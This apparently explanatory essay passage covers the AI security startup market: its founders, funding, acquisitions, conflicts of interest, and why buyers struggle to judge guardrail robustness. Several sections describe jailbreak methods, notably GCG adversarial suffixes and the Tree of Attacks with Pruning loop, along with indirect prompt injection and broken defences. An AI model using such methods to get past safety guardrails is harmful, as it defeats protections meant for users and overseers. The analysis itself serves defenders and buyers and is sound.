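Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, two of Gray Swan's founders, had studied attacks on AI systems for more than a decade at Carnegie Mellon University and helped invent the GCG attack. Fredrikson is chief executive and Kolter is chief scientist. Gray Swan was in business by July 2024, so it never had to replace a product built for fraud scores and hotel bookings, as Robust Intelligence did. Its founders' best-known recent research concerned the same systems that its customers were buying.

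In May 2026 Gray Swan raised $40 million in a round led by the venture firms Wing and Madrona. The venture arms of Samsung and of the data company Snowflake also took part. Link said Gray Swan had more than 20 customers among AI developers and other large companies, but did not say how many belonged to each group or which products they used.

AI developers and other companies buy different things from Gray Swan. According to Link, 11 recent system cards cite Gray Swan as an evaluator, including cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A system card is the document in which an AI developer reports safety tests of a model it releases. These developers employ people who could attack a model themselves, so their decision to bring in Gray Swan is a fairly good sign that it finds weaknesses they would otherwise miss. An airline or insurer that buys Cygnal, Gray Swan's guardrail, needs to know how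 often attacks get past it, and a system card about another company's model does not contain that number. A partner at Wing nonetheless connects the two in the announcement, describing the appearance in system cards as a standard that other companies' security teams now apply to their own AI.

Snowflake invested in Gray Swan and offers Gray Swan's protection inside its own software, and its chief security officer praises the product in the announcement. Snowflake may well have tested Cygnal thoroughly first, but a customer should count the investment, the partnership and the testimonial as one endorsement, from a company that now gains when Gray Swan sells more.

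### Other founders from universities

At least two companies in the field came from ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university. Petar Tsankov and Pavol Bielik, former researchers there, started LatticeFlow in 2020 with two ETH professors, Martin Vechev and Andreas Krause. Vechev was also a founder of Invariant Labs, which worked on the security of AI agents. Another founder was Florian Tramèr, an ETH professor who had led the 2020 study that circumvented thirteen defences. Snyk, a company that sells security tools to programmers, bought Invariant Labs in 2025.

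Lakera is also from Zurich, but its founders came from industry. Globes' *Check Point buys Swiss AI security co Lakera* describes them as AI experts who had worked at Google and Meta and who started the company in 2021. Check Point has owned Lakera since late 2025 and planned to make the Zurich office its global research centre for AI security, according to CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security*.

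In Britain, Peter Garraghan, a computer science professor at Lancaster University, founded Mindgard in 2022 to sell automated red teaming. The founders of Virtue AI, which started in 2024, are Bo Li of the University of Illinois, Dawn Song of Berkeley, and Carlos Guestrin and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford.

Resistant AI, which Martin Rehák and colleagues started in Prague in 2019, is harder to classify. Rehák had been a researcher at the Czech Technical University, but he had also built a security company and sold it to Cisco. Resistant AI mainly detects forged documents and fraud for financial companies, so its adversaries are more like thieves than people who hide instructions for an AI model in an email.

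### Founders from industry

HiddenLayer has raised more than any of the university companies whose funding appears in the table below. Chris Sestito, Tanner Burns and James Ballard founded it in 2022. Employbl's *HiddenLayer*, a profile on a jobs site, describes them as experienced in security and machine learning. Microsoft's venture fund and Moore Strategic Ventures led a $50 million round in 2023, and the venture arms of IBM, Capital One and the consultancy Booz Allen also invested, according to Shearman & Sterling's *HiddenLayer Raises $50 Million Series A Financing* (2023). HiddenLayer raised another $100 million in September 2026, bringing its total to about $156 million by SiliconANGLE's count.

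A company can do research without professors. HiddenLayer (2026) reports that its researchers hold 39 patents and have applied for 65 more. But patents are weak evidence of robustness, because a patent examiner checks whether an invention is new and does not try to break it.

Protect AI also started in 2022. Its founders had built machine-learning businesses at large technology companies. It was worth $400 million when it raised $60 million in August 2024, according to SecurityWeek, and Palo Alto Networks bought it eleven months later. CalypsoAI started in 2018 and had raised $43.2 million by the time F5 bought it, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 boosts AI security capabilities with acquisition of CalypsoAI* (2025). F5 sells equipment and software that direct traffic to companies' applications.

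Engineers Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo around a free, open-source tool for testing applications built on language models. According to Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, the company had raised more than $23 million and was reportedly worth $86 million in July 2025. OpenAI agreed to buy it in March 2026.

Alice began in 2018 as ActiveFence, which catalogued harmful material on the internet, and it now uses that archive to attack AI models before their developers release them. Dina (2026), in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*, reports that the investment firm Apax Digital led its August 2026 funding round and that Alice had raised $280 million in total. Its customers include Anthropic, Google and Cohere, so Gray Swan isn't the only company that the leading developers let test their unreleased models.

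| Company | Founders' background | Founded | Raised | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Harvard professor and former student | 2019 | $44 million by 2021 | Cisco, 2024 | Undisclosed by Cisco; $400 million according to Warner |
| Gray Swan | Carnegie Mellon researchers | By 2024 | At least $40 million | None | |
| Lakera | AI experts from Google and Meta | 2021 | About $30 million | Check Point, 2025 | About $190 million, net cash |
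| HiddenLayer | Security and machine learning | 2022 | About $156 million | None | |
| Protect AI | Technology companies | 2022 | At least $60 million | Palo Alto Networks, 2025 | $634.5 million |
| CalypsoAI | Industry | 2018 | $43.2 million | F5, 2025 | $145.2 million |
| Promptfoo | Software engineers | 2024 | More than $23 million | OpenAI, agreed 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Alice | Online safety | 2018 | $280 million | None | |

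Investors and acquirers have not clearly paid more for companies founded by professors. Protect AI sold for the highest price in the table, and HiddenLayer and Alice have each raised several times as much as Gray Swan. A month after Gray Swan's round, Straiker, founded in 2024 to secure AI agents, raised $64 million (Alspach, 2026, *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*). Robust Intelligence sold for the most relative to its funding, about nine times what it had raised, if Warner's figure is right. CalypsoAI sold for a little over three times what it had raised.

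These figures show no advantage for companies with academic founders. One might expect an advantage if their defences were much harder to beat and customers could see the difference, but eight companies that raised money in different years and sold different things can't settle the question. Professors may also be slower to hire salespeople, or less interested in doing so, which would lower their companies' figures however good the products were.

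### Why larger companies bought them

Established security vendors mostly bought these companies to fill gaps in their product lines. Check Point (2025) said Lakera would let it offer end-to-end AI security, and in early 2026 it bought another startup, Cyata, which finds the AI agents running on a company's computers. CTech lists three similar purchases by competitors: Cato Networks bought Aim, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, and Tenable bought Apex. Once several vendors offer AI security, a vendor without it risks losing customers who want to buy all their security products from one company.

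For Palo Alto Networks this is an explicit strategy: it tells shareholders in a quarterly filing that it wants to replace customers' many separate security products with a few platforms of its own. An acquired product can help with that before it earns much, because a salesperson who gets a meeting about AI agents can also sell firewalls there. According to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks Q4 2025 Earnings*, chief executive Nikesh Arora credited Protect AI with helping to start conversations about AI security.

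Cisco gave a more technical reason. It planned to build Robust Intelligence's checks into networking and security products that already handled its customers' data, so that it could see all of a customer's AI traffic. This would help with content that never reaches the guardrail. A startup has to persuade each customer's engineers to send it every email and tool call, whereas Cisco's equipment may already carry much of that traffic. F5, which sits between users and applications, is in a similar position with CalypsoAI. This placement lets the detector check more traffic but doesn't make it better at recognising a cleverly worded attack.

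OpenAI bought Promptfoo, a tool that tests AI models, including OpenAI's own. Kovacs reports that OpenAI plans to build it into Frontier, its platform for companies that create and run AI agents, where it will attack those agents automatically and record the results. The obvious worry is the tool's independence. When F5 announced the CalypsoAI deal six months earlier, it quoted the research firm Gartner, which advised companies to stay independent of any single AI model provider and described independence from the model developers as what sets this market apart. The advice is sensible, although F5 had a product to sell on that basis. OpenAI has good reason to find flaws in its customers' agents before criminals do, but much less reason to publish a test on which a competitor's model does better.

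OpenAI has said it will keep developing Promptfoo's free, open-source version. As long as the code stays open, anyone can read the tests and run them on any developer's model, which somewhat reduces the worry that a new owner could quietly remove a test that made its own models look bad. Customers of a closed red-teaming product can't check whether this has happened.

None of the acquirers has publicly justified its purchase with a measured comparison against competing products, though they may have made such comparisons in private. A company about to spend $600 million can afford to have its engineers attack the product for a few weeks, and Cisco had invested in Robust Intelligence before buying it. But an acquirer can accept a detector that misses many attacks today if the team seems able to improve it, while a customer has to rely on the detector as it is now.

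### Inside a larger contract

Companies that acquire startups soon merge the startups' products into their own. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025 and finished integrating the startup's technology into its AI security platform with the launch of Prisma AIRS 2.0 that October. The platform covers model scanning, red teaming and protection of live systems, and is part of the company's network-security range.

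Customers benefit in some ways when a large vendor sells these products. They have one supplier to call, and the vendor is less likely than a startup to run out of money during a contract. Companies that would never have looked for a prompt-injection detector may end up with one switched on. The vendor also sees attacks on many more customers than a startup would, and it can use them for training if the contracts allow it.

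Bundling removes a signal about quality. When a company buys a guardrail on its own, it has to decide whether the guardrail is worth the money each time the contract ends. If an employee has shown that a reworded instruction gets through, the company can cancel, and the vendor notices. If the guardrail is bundled with firewalls, the company will probably renew because of the firewalls. Palo Alto Networks (2025) reports that most of its contracts combine several products and services, and that subscription and support contracts typically last one to five years.

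Sales figures also become harder to interpret. Palo Alto Networks divides the revenue from a combined contract in proportion to what each part would cost if sold separately. Suppose a customer pays $1 million for firewalls, support and AI security, which would cost $900,000, $250,000 and $100,000 separately. AI security makes up 8% of the $1.25 million total, so the company records $80,000 of the payment as AI security revenue, even if the customer had no interest in AI security and accepted it only because the whole package was cheap. Where the company has no record of separate sales, it estimates the separate price from its pricing model and sales strategy. These are ordinary accounting methods, and they work for recording revenue in the right period. But growth in AI security revenue allocated this way can't show that customers compared the product with others and preferred it.

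Resellers might make that comparison on customers' behalf. Palo Alto Networks sells mainly through distributors, which supply resellers, which supply the final customers. Alspach describes how one large reseller, Presidio, tries to separate startups with lasting use from those that offer only a narrow feature. Its team asks whether a startup solves a pressing problem and offers something that others lack. Those are reasonable criteria for choosing a business partner, but a team could apply both without testing the product against attacks.

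### What the money shows

A large funding round means that investors expect a company to become worth more. They may have looked closely at the technology, but they can make a good return on a product that sells well even if it protects poorly, provided they sell their shares before customers find out. Funding still has some practical value to customers, because HiddenLayer can pay researchers to study new attacks for longer than a company with $5 million can, and it is more likely to be around to support its customers in two years.

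Reports differ on Alice's valuation, which the company's own announcement did not give. Dina reports that Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told Bloomberg it was close to $1 billion, while the Israeli newspaper Calcalist put it at $700 million to $800 million. Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m* gives $800 million, from unnamed sources. If the whole $140 million went into new shares, investors received about 14% of the company at the highest of these valuations and 20% at the lowest. Alice's ability to break models doesn't depend on which figure is right. One investor, SentinelOne, sells security products to some of the same customers, so it probably knows the field well, but it may also have wanted a stake in a possible rival or a future acquisition.

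HiddenLayer announced that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had grown more than tenfold in a year, but gave no amounts. Sestito later said that the total was in the tens of millions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE. If it was $30 million, it had been below $3 million a year earlier, when the company was three years old and had already raised $56 million. Such fast growth suggests that most customers had been using the product for less than a year, though the increase could also have come largely from a few big contracts. HiddenLayer reports more than 50 new platform customers and an unnamed developer of AI models with 700 million weekly users.

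Alice's figures also don't show how large its AI business is. Coverager's *Alice raises $140M for AI safety and security* reports the company's claim that this business grew more than 500% in two years, or to more than six times its earlier size. The whole company's annual recurring revenue is close to $100 million, but that includes an older online safety business. The AI business could therefore have grown from $2 million to $12 million, or from $12 million to $72 million.

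A renewal rate would be more informative than either multiple. Customers notice within days if their chatbot keeps refusing harmless questions, and can leave at the end of the contract, but they may never notice that a guardrail let through a well-disguised instruction. High renewals would therefore be decent evidence that a product raises few false alarms, but poor evidence that it stops a determined attacker. HiddenLayer's announcement gives the number of new customers and no renewal rate.

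Acquisition prices seem more reliable than valuations because somebody pays them, but the first published figure is often too high. CTech and Globes estimated that Check Point would pay $300 million for Lakera. Check Point (2026) later reported paying about $190 million in net cash, which normally means the cash paid minus the cash the acquired company held. F5 announced a price of $180 million for CalypsoAI but recorded $145.2 million in its accounts (F5, 2026). The press estimate of $650 million to $700 million for Protect AI was much closer to the recorded $634.5 million.

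Estimates of an acquisition's price may exceed the purchase price in the buyer's accounts partly because they include money meant to keep the staff. Palo Alto Networks gave Protect AI's employees share awards worth $106.5 million to replace the ones they held. It counted $27.1 million of this as part of the purchase price, because the employees had already earned it, and is treating the other $79.4 million as pay for work after the acquisition. An estimate that includes all the awards will therefore be higher than the price in the accounts, even when both figures are correct.

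The accounts also show how an acquirer divides the purchase price. The table compares the two AI security companies with Dig and Talon, startups in other areas of security that Palo Alto Networks bought in 2023.

| Company | Price | Technology | Technology as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | $634.5 million | $70.0 million | 11% |
| CalypsoAI | $145.2 million | $16.9 million | 12% |
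| Dig | $255.4 million | $45.4 million | 18% |
| Talon | $458.6 million | $131.4 million | 29% |

Nearly all of the rest is goodwill, the part of the price that accountants can't assign to any separately valued asset. Goodwill was $515.8 million for Protect AI and $114.2 million for CalypsoAI. Palo Alto Networks attributes the Protect AI goodwill mainly to the company's workforce and the expected benefits of combining its technology with Palo Alto's own platforms. It put no separate value on Protect AI's customers. When it bought part of IBM's QRadar security business the year before, it valued the customer relationships at $464 million and the technology at only $12 million. F5 expected CalypsoAI to have no material effect on its revenue. So these acquirers were paying mostly for people and future sales, and existing customers' satisfaction with the products contributed little to the recorded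 price.

Accounting rules don't let a company list its employees as an asset, so a research team's skill is counted in goodwill, and the low shares don't show that the technology was poor. That skill may be what keeps a detector useful as attacks change. In the accounts, Protect AI's technology has a life of only five years, and CalypsoAI's a little over four.

But a higher share wouldn't have shown that the technology was robust, either. F5 bases the useful life of an acquired asset on the cash it expects the asset to bring in. On that basis, a detector that was easy to fool could still look valuable if it sold well, until customers discovered the weakness.

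## What academic founders bring and where their interests conflict

Some sellers point customers to their founders' research. *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*, the venture firm Madrona's explanation of its investment in Gray Swan, credits the founders' lab with the field's foundational attack and defence techniques and mentions twice that Zico Kolter serves on OpenAI's board. Madrona also calls Gray Swan's product the most effective on the market but cites no test comparing it with any other. How much weight a buyer should give a professor's record depends on how much of the research is in the product and on the professor's other interests.

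### From Carnegie Mellon to Gray Swan

Kolter is known for work on both defending and attacking AI models. When OpenAI announced his appointment to its board in August 2024, it credited him with the first methods for building deep networks with guaranteed robustness and with automated attacks, published in 2023, that bypassed the safeguards of language models.

The guarantees are certificates. One of the best known comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter, which gives the exact guarantee for a vote among noisy copies of an image. If the noise has spread $\sigma$, the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, then no change to the image smaller than

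$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the winning label. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $R$ is about 0.64. In practice the defender estimates the two probabilities from samples, which leaves a small chance of error.

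Inside that radius, an adaptive attacker has no advantage, because the proof holds however the attacker finds the change. But the radius is small. On a standard collection of photographs, the researchers could certify correct answers for 49% of images against changes of size up to 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in a small colour photograph, moves each number by about a third of the smallest step an 8-bit file can store.

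Cygnal doesn't seem to use any of this work. Gray Swan's documentation doesn't give a range of input changes within which the guardrail's score provably stays on the same side of the threshold. That is understandable, since nobody has a good way to define a small change to an email. Still, buyers shouldn't assume that the guardrail comes with a guarantee just because Gray Swan's chief scientist pioneered guaranteed robustness.

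The attacks carried over into products much more directly. GCG, the attack that Kolter and Matt Fredrikson helped invent, uses the gradients of an openly available model to choose which word fragments to swap, and the resulting string often works on closed models too. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, also searches for inputs that break a particular target.

The threat model has changed even here. In GCG, a user adds a string of near-gibberish to a forbidden request. Gray Swan's largest public contest, in autumn 2026, concerned indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never talks to the model directly. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI paid for the $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. The founders' experience surely helps with the newer problem, but the published results on GCG don't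 measure how well anyone has solved it.

### From robust optimisation to Robust Intelligence

Yaron Singer's academic work was further from his company's product. Much of it concerned algorithms that have to make good decisions from unreliable data. In *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017), he and three co-authors studied how to choose a single solution that does well even in the worst of several scenarios:

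$$\min_x \; \max_{i} \; L_i(x),$$

where $L_i(x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ in scenario $i$. For a bank, $x$ could be a fraud model, and the scenarios could be an ordinary month, the Christmas rush and a month of faulty data from mobile phones.

The method assumes the bank can already train a decent model for any fixed mixture of the scenarios. The bank starts with an even mixture, checks where the resulting model does badly, gives those scenarios more weight and trains again. After many rounds it has a collection of models. If it picks one at random for each payment, its expected loss in the worst scenario is close to the best its training procedure allows.

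Robust Intelligence's early stress tests kept part of robust optimisation. The software searched for the worst scenario on a list when it compared groups of customers and found that the fraud model did worse on mobile payments. But the test most like an attack averaged the change in score over ten payments, whereas robust optimisation would have used the largest change. Even the full method protects only against scenarios that someone has listed, and a thief can invent another.

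Singer's general suspicion of predictions probably carried over best. The founding team told Warner that the company had first worked on small errors that were "bad for business but not the end of the world". That fairly describes quality assurance, which Expedia mainly wanted.

The company's research and product moved closer together after it turned to language models in 2023. Two published attacks are behind its later firewall. GCG came from the group at Carnegie Mellon, and Singer co-wrote the other, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, with colleagues at the company and at Yale. In that method, one language model writes several versions of an attack, and a second discards those that have drifted off topic. The rest go to the target, the second model scores the replies, and the best attempts are the basis for the next round. The method needs only black-box access, so it suits a company testing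 a customer's chatbot. The paper appeared at the end of 2023, so in this case the research followed the company's move into language models.

### What a professor's name is worth

There are decent reasons to prefer academic founders. Their earlier work is public, and other researchers have had years to attack it. The theorem behind randomised smoothing still stands, and anyone can download GCG and see that it works. Professors also have a reputation to lose. If a product fails in public, a salesperson can move to another company more easily than a professor can escape the judgement of colleagues. And people who have broken other people's defences should know what a serious test looks like. Florian Tramèr, for example, had helped break thirteen defences before he co-founded Invariant Labs.

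An academic founder should raise a buyer's confidence in a guardrail only if professors are more common behind good guardrails than weak ones. Suppose that one guardrail in five is good, meaning it would hold up against a determined attacker, and that professors founded the companies behind 30% of the good guardrails and 20% of the weak ones. Learning that a guardrail has an academic founder then raises the chance that it is good from 20% to about 27%. Nobody knows the real proportions, because measuring them would require knowing which products are good.

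The reputation argument also depends on failures becoming public, but a company that loses invoices to a hidden instruction may never notice the loss or disclose it. A professor's standing among colleagues rests mostly on papers, which remain sound even if the product performs poorly. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, was careful about lending his name when he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That advice seems useful for buyers of guardrails too.

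Skill at attacking models is limited evidence of skill at defending them, because an attacker needs only one input that works, while a defender has to deal with all of them. In 2024 Kolter, Fredrikson and several colleagues proposed a defence called circuit breakers, which trains a language model so that its internal state becomes useless once it starts to produce something harmful. The following year, Nasr and colleagues got past it and eleven other defences. Its failure therefore hardly counts against its inventors in particular, but their long experience of breaking models didn't prevent it.

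People who aren't academics can also be good at attacking AI models. The most successful contestant in Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, and Fredrikson told Kahn that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could probably become fairly competent without years of experience. But he also said that attacking agents takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. If he is right, the professors' advantage may be growing.

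Published attacks also create demand for protection. The team behind Gray Swan got ChatGPT to produce insults and bomb recipes in 2023, according to The Bradford Era's *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024). Publishing the method is normal practice in computer security, and it helped everyone who defends such systems, including Gray Swan's competitors. But in Link's announcement the same research is a selling point, presented as proof that the threats were "inevitable". The research is good evidence that customers have a problem, but not that Cygnal solves it. Since Cygnal also relies on trained models, a customer might reasonably ask how well it resists the founders' own methods.

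Robust Intelligence sold its later product in a similar way. Its first paying customer for generative AI, a Fortune 100 company, agreed to a pilot, which exposed major vulnerabilities, and then immediately extended the contract. A customer can check the results of such a pilot, because an attack on its own system either works or doesn't, but it learns much less about whether the firewall will stop future attacks.

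Research on university spin-offs mostly measures whether companies raise money and survive, so it doesn't fill the gap. In a 2002 study of 134 companies founded on MIT inventions, Scott Shane and Toby Stuart found that companies whose founders already knew venture investors were more likely to raise venture capital and less likely to fail. Connections also helped Singer. The Sequoia partner who became his first investor introduced him to JPMorgan Chase's head of AI and quantum security after the bank had initially said no. Such connections can help a professor's company do well whether or not its detector is hard to fool.

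### Testing a competitor's product

Peter Garraghan and colleagues at Lancaster University and Mindgard have published attacks on other companies' guardrails. Mindgard sells red teaming, and customers want more of it when guardrails look weak. Gray Swan sells a guardrail and ranks AI models, including some from its own customers. People with this much expertise tend to have commercial ties, so ignoring all their results would discard much of what outsiders know about these products.

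When a researcher has a stake in a vendor, readers should treat the researcher's successful attacks differently from the failed ones. If the researcher publishes an attack that gets past a competitor's guardrail, along with the text and settings, anyone can run it, and the researcher's finances don't affect whether it works. If the researcher reports that a guardrail withstood every attack, the result depends on how hard the researcher tried, which readers can't easily check.

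Comparisons between products are the most exposed to founders' conflicts of interest. Suppose each attempt to get past either of two guardrails has an independent 1% chance of success. A tester who makes 50 attempts on the first has about a 40% chance of getting past it at least once. With 500 attempts on the second, the chance is over 99%. If only the second fails, the tester could report both results honestly, and readers would still conclude that the first product was far better. A tester can also choose which products to include, which threshold to use and whether to publish at all. None of this requires bad faith, because people tend to look harder for faults in a competitor's work than in their own.

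In a 2017 review for the medical research network Cochrane, Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies did. The figure may not be the same in AI security, where anyone can rerun a published attack in an afternoon without recruiting patients. But it does suggest that readers should know which researchers own stakes in AI security companies.

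Disclosure rules only partly inform buyers about researchers' financial interests. The US National Science Foundation, which funds a good deal of academic computer science, requires universities to have a written policy under which researchers tell the university about outside financial interests that their funded work could affect. The university then decides how to respond, and can require public disclosure, appoint an independent monitor, change the research plan or make the researcher sell the stake. A customer comparing guardrails will usually never see the researcher's report. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, has asked authors since 2020 to declare their funding and competing interests in the paper. Neither rule covers company blogs, where many product comparisons appear.

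### Kolter's two roles

Kolter co-founded Gray Swan and also chairs the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, one of Gray Swan's customers. Gray Swan tests OpenAI's models before release, and Madrona lists OpenAI among the AI developers that use Gray Swan's products. Kolter discloses both roles on his website, along with his university post and a job at Bosch. OpenAI's 2024 announcement and Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* both described him as Gray Swan's chief technical advisor. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company, confirmed in September 2026 that he still chaired the committee.

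Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which sets conditions for OpenAI's restructuring, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. In *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could delay a release until OpenAI met certain conditions, but declined to say whether it ever had. He later testified in court that the committee had formally requested two delays and caused others by asking for more data, and that OpenAI had not pushed back.

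Kolter's two roles could conflict in several ways. If the OpenAI committee he chairs asks for more testing before a release, some of that work could go to Gray Swan, which he co-founded. But Gray Swan also gains from staying on good terms with OpenAI's managers, and a committee chair sometimes has to annoy them. If Gray Swan's findings reach the committee, Kolter has to judge evidence from his own company. Competitors' secrets are another concern, because Gray Swan runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes on models without their safeguards, and Kolter sits on the board of one of those developers. Kahn reports that the participants sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic and Google DeepMind still work with Gray Swan although Kolter's board seat is public, so they presumably find the arrangement acceptable.

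These are features of the structure, and there is no sign that any of them has affected a decision. The arrangement also has an advantage, because few people know as much as Kolter about how language models fail. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that Kolter had the right sort of background and seemed a good choice. When he joined the board, Kolter said, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing." That is a reason to hire firms like Gray Swan, and an equally good reason to have someone else check on Gray Swan.

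The California agreement deals mainly with a different conflict, between safety and OpenAI's profits. It keeps the committee's chair off the for-profit board, a condition that also appears in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The chair can still attend that board's meetings and receives its regular information. On safety matters, the for-profit company's charter bars its board and the committee from considering stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest" besides the mission. Read literally, this wording also bars them from considering a director's stake in a supplier.

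Two of the agreement's other safeguards don't apply to Kolter because he isn't on the for-profit board. One requires most of that board's directors to have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The other requires yearly training on the duties of directors who serve on both boards. But the agreement also requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies across OpenAI, and Kolter owes the nonprofit the ordinary duty of loyalty. OpenAI had already said in March 2024 that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy.

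OpenAI has not disclosed the details of that policy, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring. It is therefore not publicly known whether Kolter must step aside when Gray Swan comes up. In its report, the campaign counts six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Four of the six run companies that are OpenAI customers or build on its models. The campaign does not include Kolter in the six, even though Gray Swan sells to OpenAI.

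OpenAI has been more explicit about conflicts of interest in related cases. When Christiano joined the committee, the OpenAI Foundation published a note saying that he would recuse himself, in his government job, from all model evaluations and all matters related to OpenAI. The recusal protects the government's work rather than the committee's, but it is clear and public. In November 2026 OpenAI invited four outside organisations, not including Gray Swan, to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for this work, including conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

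Selling the stake would be the most thorough remedy. Dan Hendrycks, another co-founder of Gray Swan, announced in July 2024 that he would give up his shares, after critics objected that a California AI safety bill backed by his nonprofit could bring the company business. But this remedy is expensive, and requiring it of everyone might leave safety committees short of people with experience breaking models. A published recusal rule would cost much less. It would need to cover Gray Swan's contracts with OpenAI, any Gray Swan findings that reach the committee, and what Kolter may learn about competitors' unreleased models.

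## Why a buyer cannot easily check a robustness claim

Buyers give weight to founders, investors and well-known customers partly because they have trouble measuring the product itself. Economists have studied such markets since 1970, and their theory gives some idea of when good products survive in them.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) takes used cars as its main example, and *Information Security Economics* (Anderson and Moore) gives a short version with numbers. A town has 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are well maintained and worth $2,000 each, and fifty are "lemons" worth $1,000 each. The owners know which kind they have, but buyers can't tell, so a buyer would offer about $1,500. No owner of a good car accepts that, so only lemons stay on sale, and the price drops to about $1,000. The good cars go unsold even though people would pay $2,000 for a car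 they knew to be good.

With many grades of quality, the whole market can vanish. Akerlof supposes that quality $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that a car is worth $x$ to its owner but $\tfrac{3}{2}x$ to a buyer. At a price $p$, owners offer only the cars with quality below $p$. The average quality on offer is then $p/2$, and the average car is worth

$$\frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{p}{2} = \frac{3p}{4} < p$$

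to a buyer, which is less than the price. At a price of 1, for example, the cars on offer are worth 0.75 to buyers on average. If the price falls to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the rest are worth about 0.56. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody sells a car, although each car is worth half as much again to a buyer as to its owner.

Strong guardrails can still sell if they make up enough of the market. Suppose a strong guardrail costs its vendor $80,000 a year per customer and is worth $100,000 to the customer, while a weak one costs $20,000 and is worth $30,000. If half the guardrails on sale are strong, a customer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $65,000, the average value, and the strong vendors lose money. If more than about 71% are strong, the customer will pay over $80,000, which covers the strong vendors' costs.

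A guardrail vendor that can't charge more for a stronger product would probably stay in the market, because copying software costs almost nothing. Much of its expense goes to research and collecting new attacks. It could cut the research and keep selling, and its customers might not notice for years.

### From cars to security products

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, brought the lemons argument into computer security. He and Moore argued that people who can't tell good antivirus software from bad have no reason to pay $20 for the better product when they can buy a worse one for $10.

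*A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) begins with Secustick, a memory stick that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Its maker claimed that French intelligence had approved it. The technology site Tweakers.net broke its security and found that it neither erased nor encrypted the data. Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, admitted that he couldn't tell whether a competing stick he had been sent was any better. He also recalled that more than a hundred firewalls competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that those that were easy to set up and didn't annoy people won. This is one expert's recollection, but guardrail vendors also advertise features buyers can check, such as installation within hours and delays measured in milliseconds.

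Some of the theory's assumptions fit guardrails well. Good design and testing take time, so strong products cost more to make and, as Schneier observes, weaker ones reach the market sooner and at a lower price. Buyers also can't tell in advance which product detects a larger share of attacks.

Sellers may not know how secure their products are either. Anderson and Moore concede that security is sometimes "even worse than a lemons market" because the vendor doesn't know how secure its own software is. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that sellers are as ill-informed as buyers, and so rejects the lemons model in favor of the account in the essay *The Market for Silver Bullets*.

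Guardrail vendors are probably somewhere between the two. If a vendor's own testers get past its detector every week, the vendor knows the product is weak, but its customers don't. When the testers keep failing, the vendor learns only that those particular testers didn't get past it. Sellers therefore know more than buyers about bad products, but not necessarily about good ones, and even an honest vendor may be unable to confirm that its product is strong.

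Leichter (2007) also objected, in the mailing-list message *interesting paper on the economics of security*, that copies of a security product are all the same, unlike used cars. If thousands of companies run the same guardrail, one careful test could inform all of them. This is a good reason to think the problem can be reduced. But customers choose their own thresholds and which content the guardrail sees, and vendors retrain their detectors, so results don't transfer perfectly or stay current for long. The company that pays for the test also helps its competitors for free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to do it.

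### When use doesn't reveal quality

The owner of a lemon usually finds out within months. Economists call a product whose quality becomes clear with use an experience good. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) gives wine as an example and contrasts it with search goods such as clothes, which people can inspect before they buy. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for products whose quality remains uncertain even after use.

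In such markets, buyers can't reliably tell from the outcome whether the seller served them well. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that brake shoes replaced too early work just as well as ones replaced on time, so a satisfied driver may have paid for a replacement they didn't need. A wisdom tooth can start to hurt even though it was healthy at the last check-up, so the pain doesn't show that the dentist was careless.

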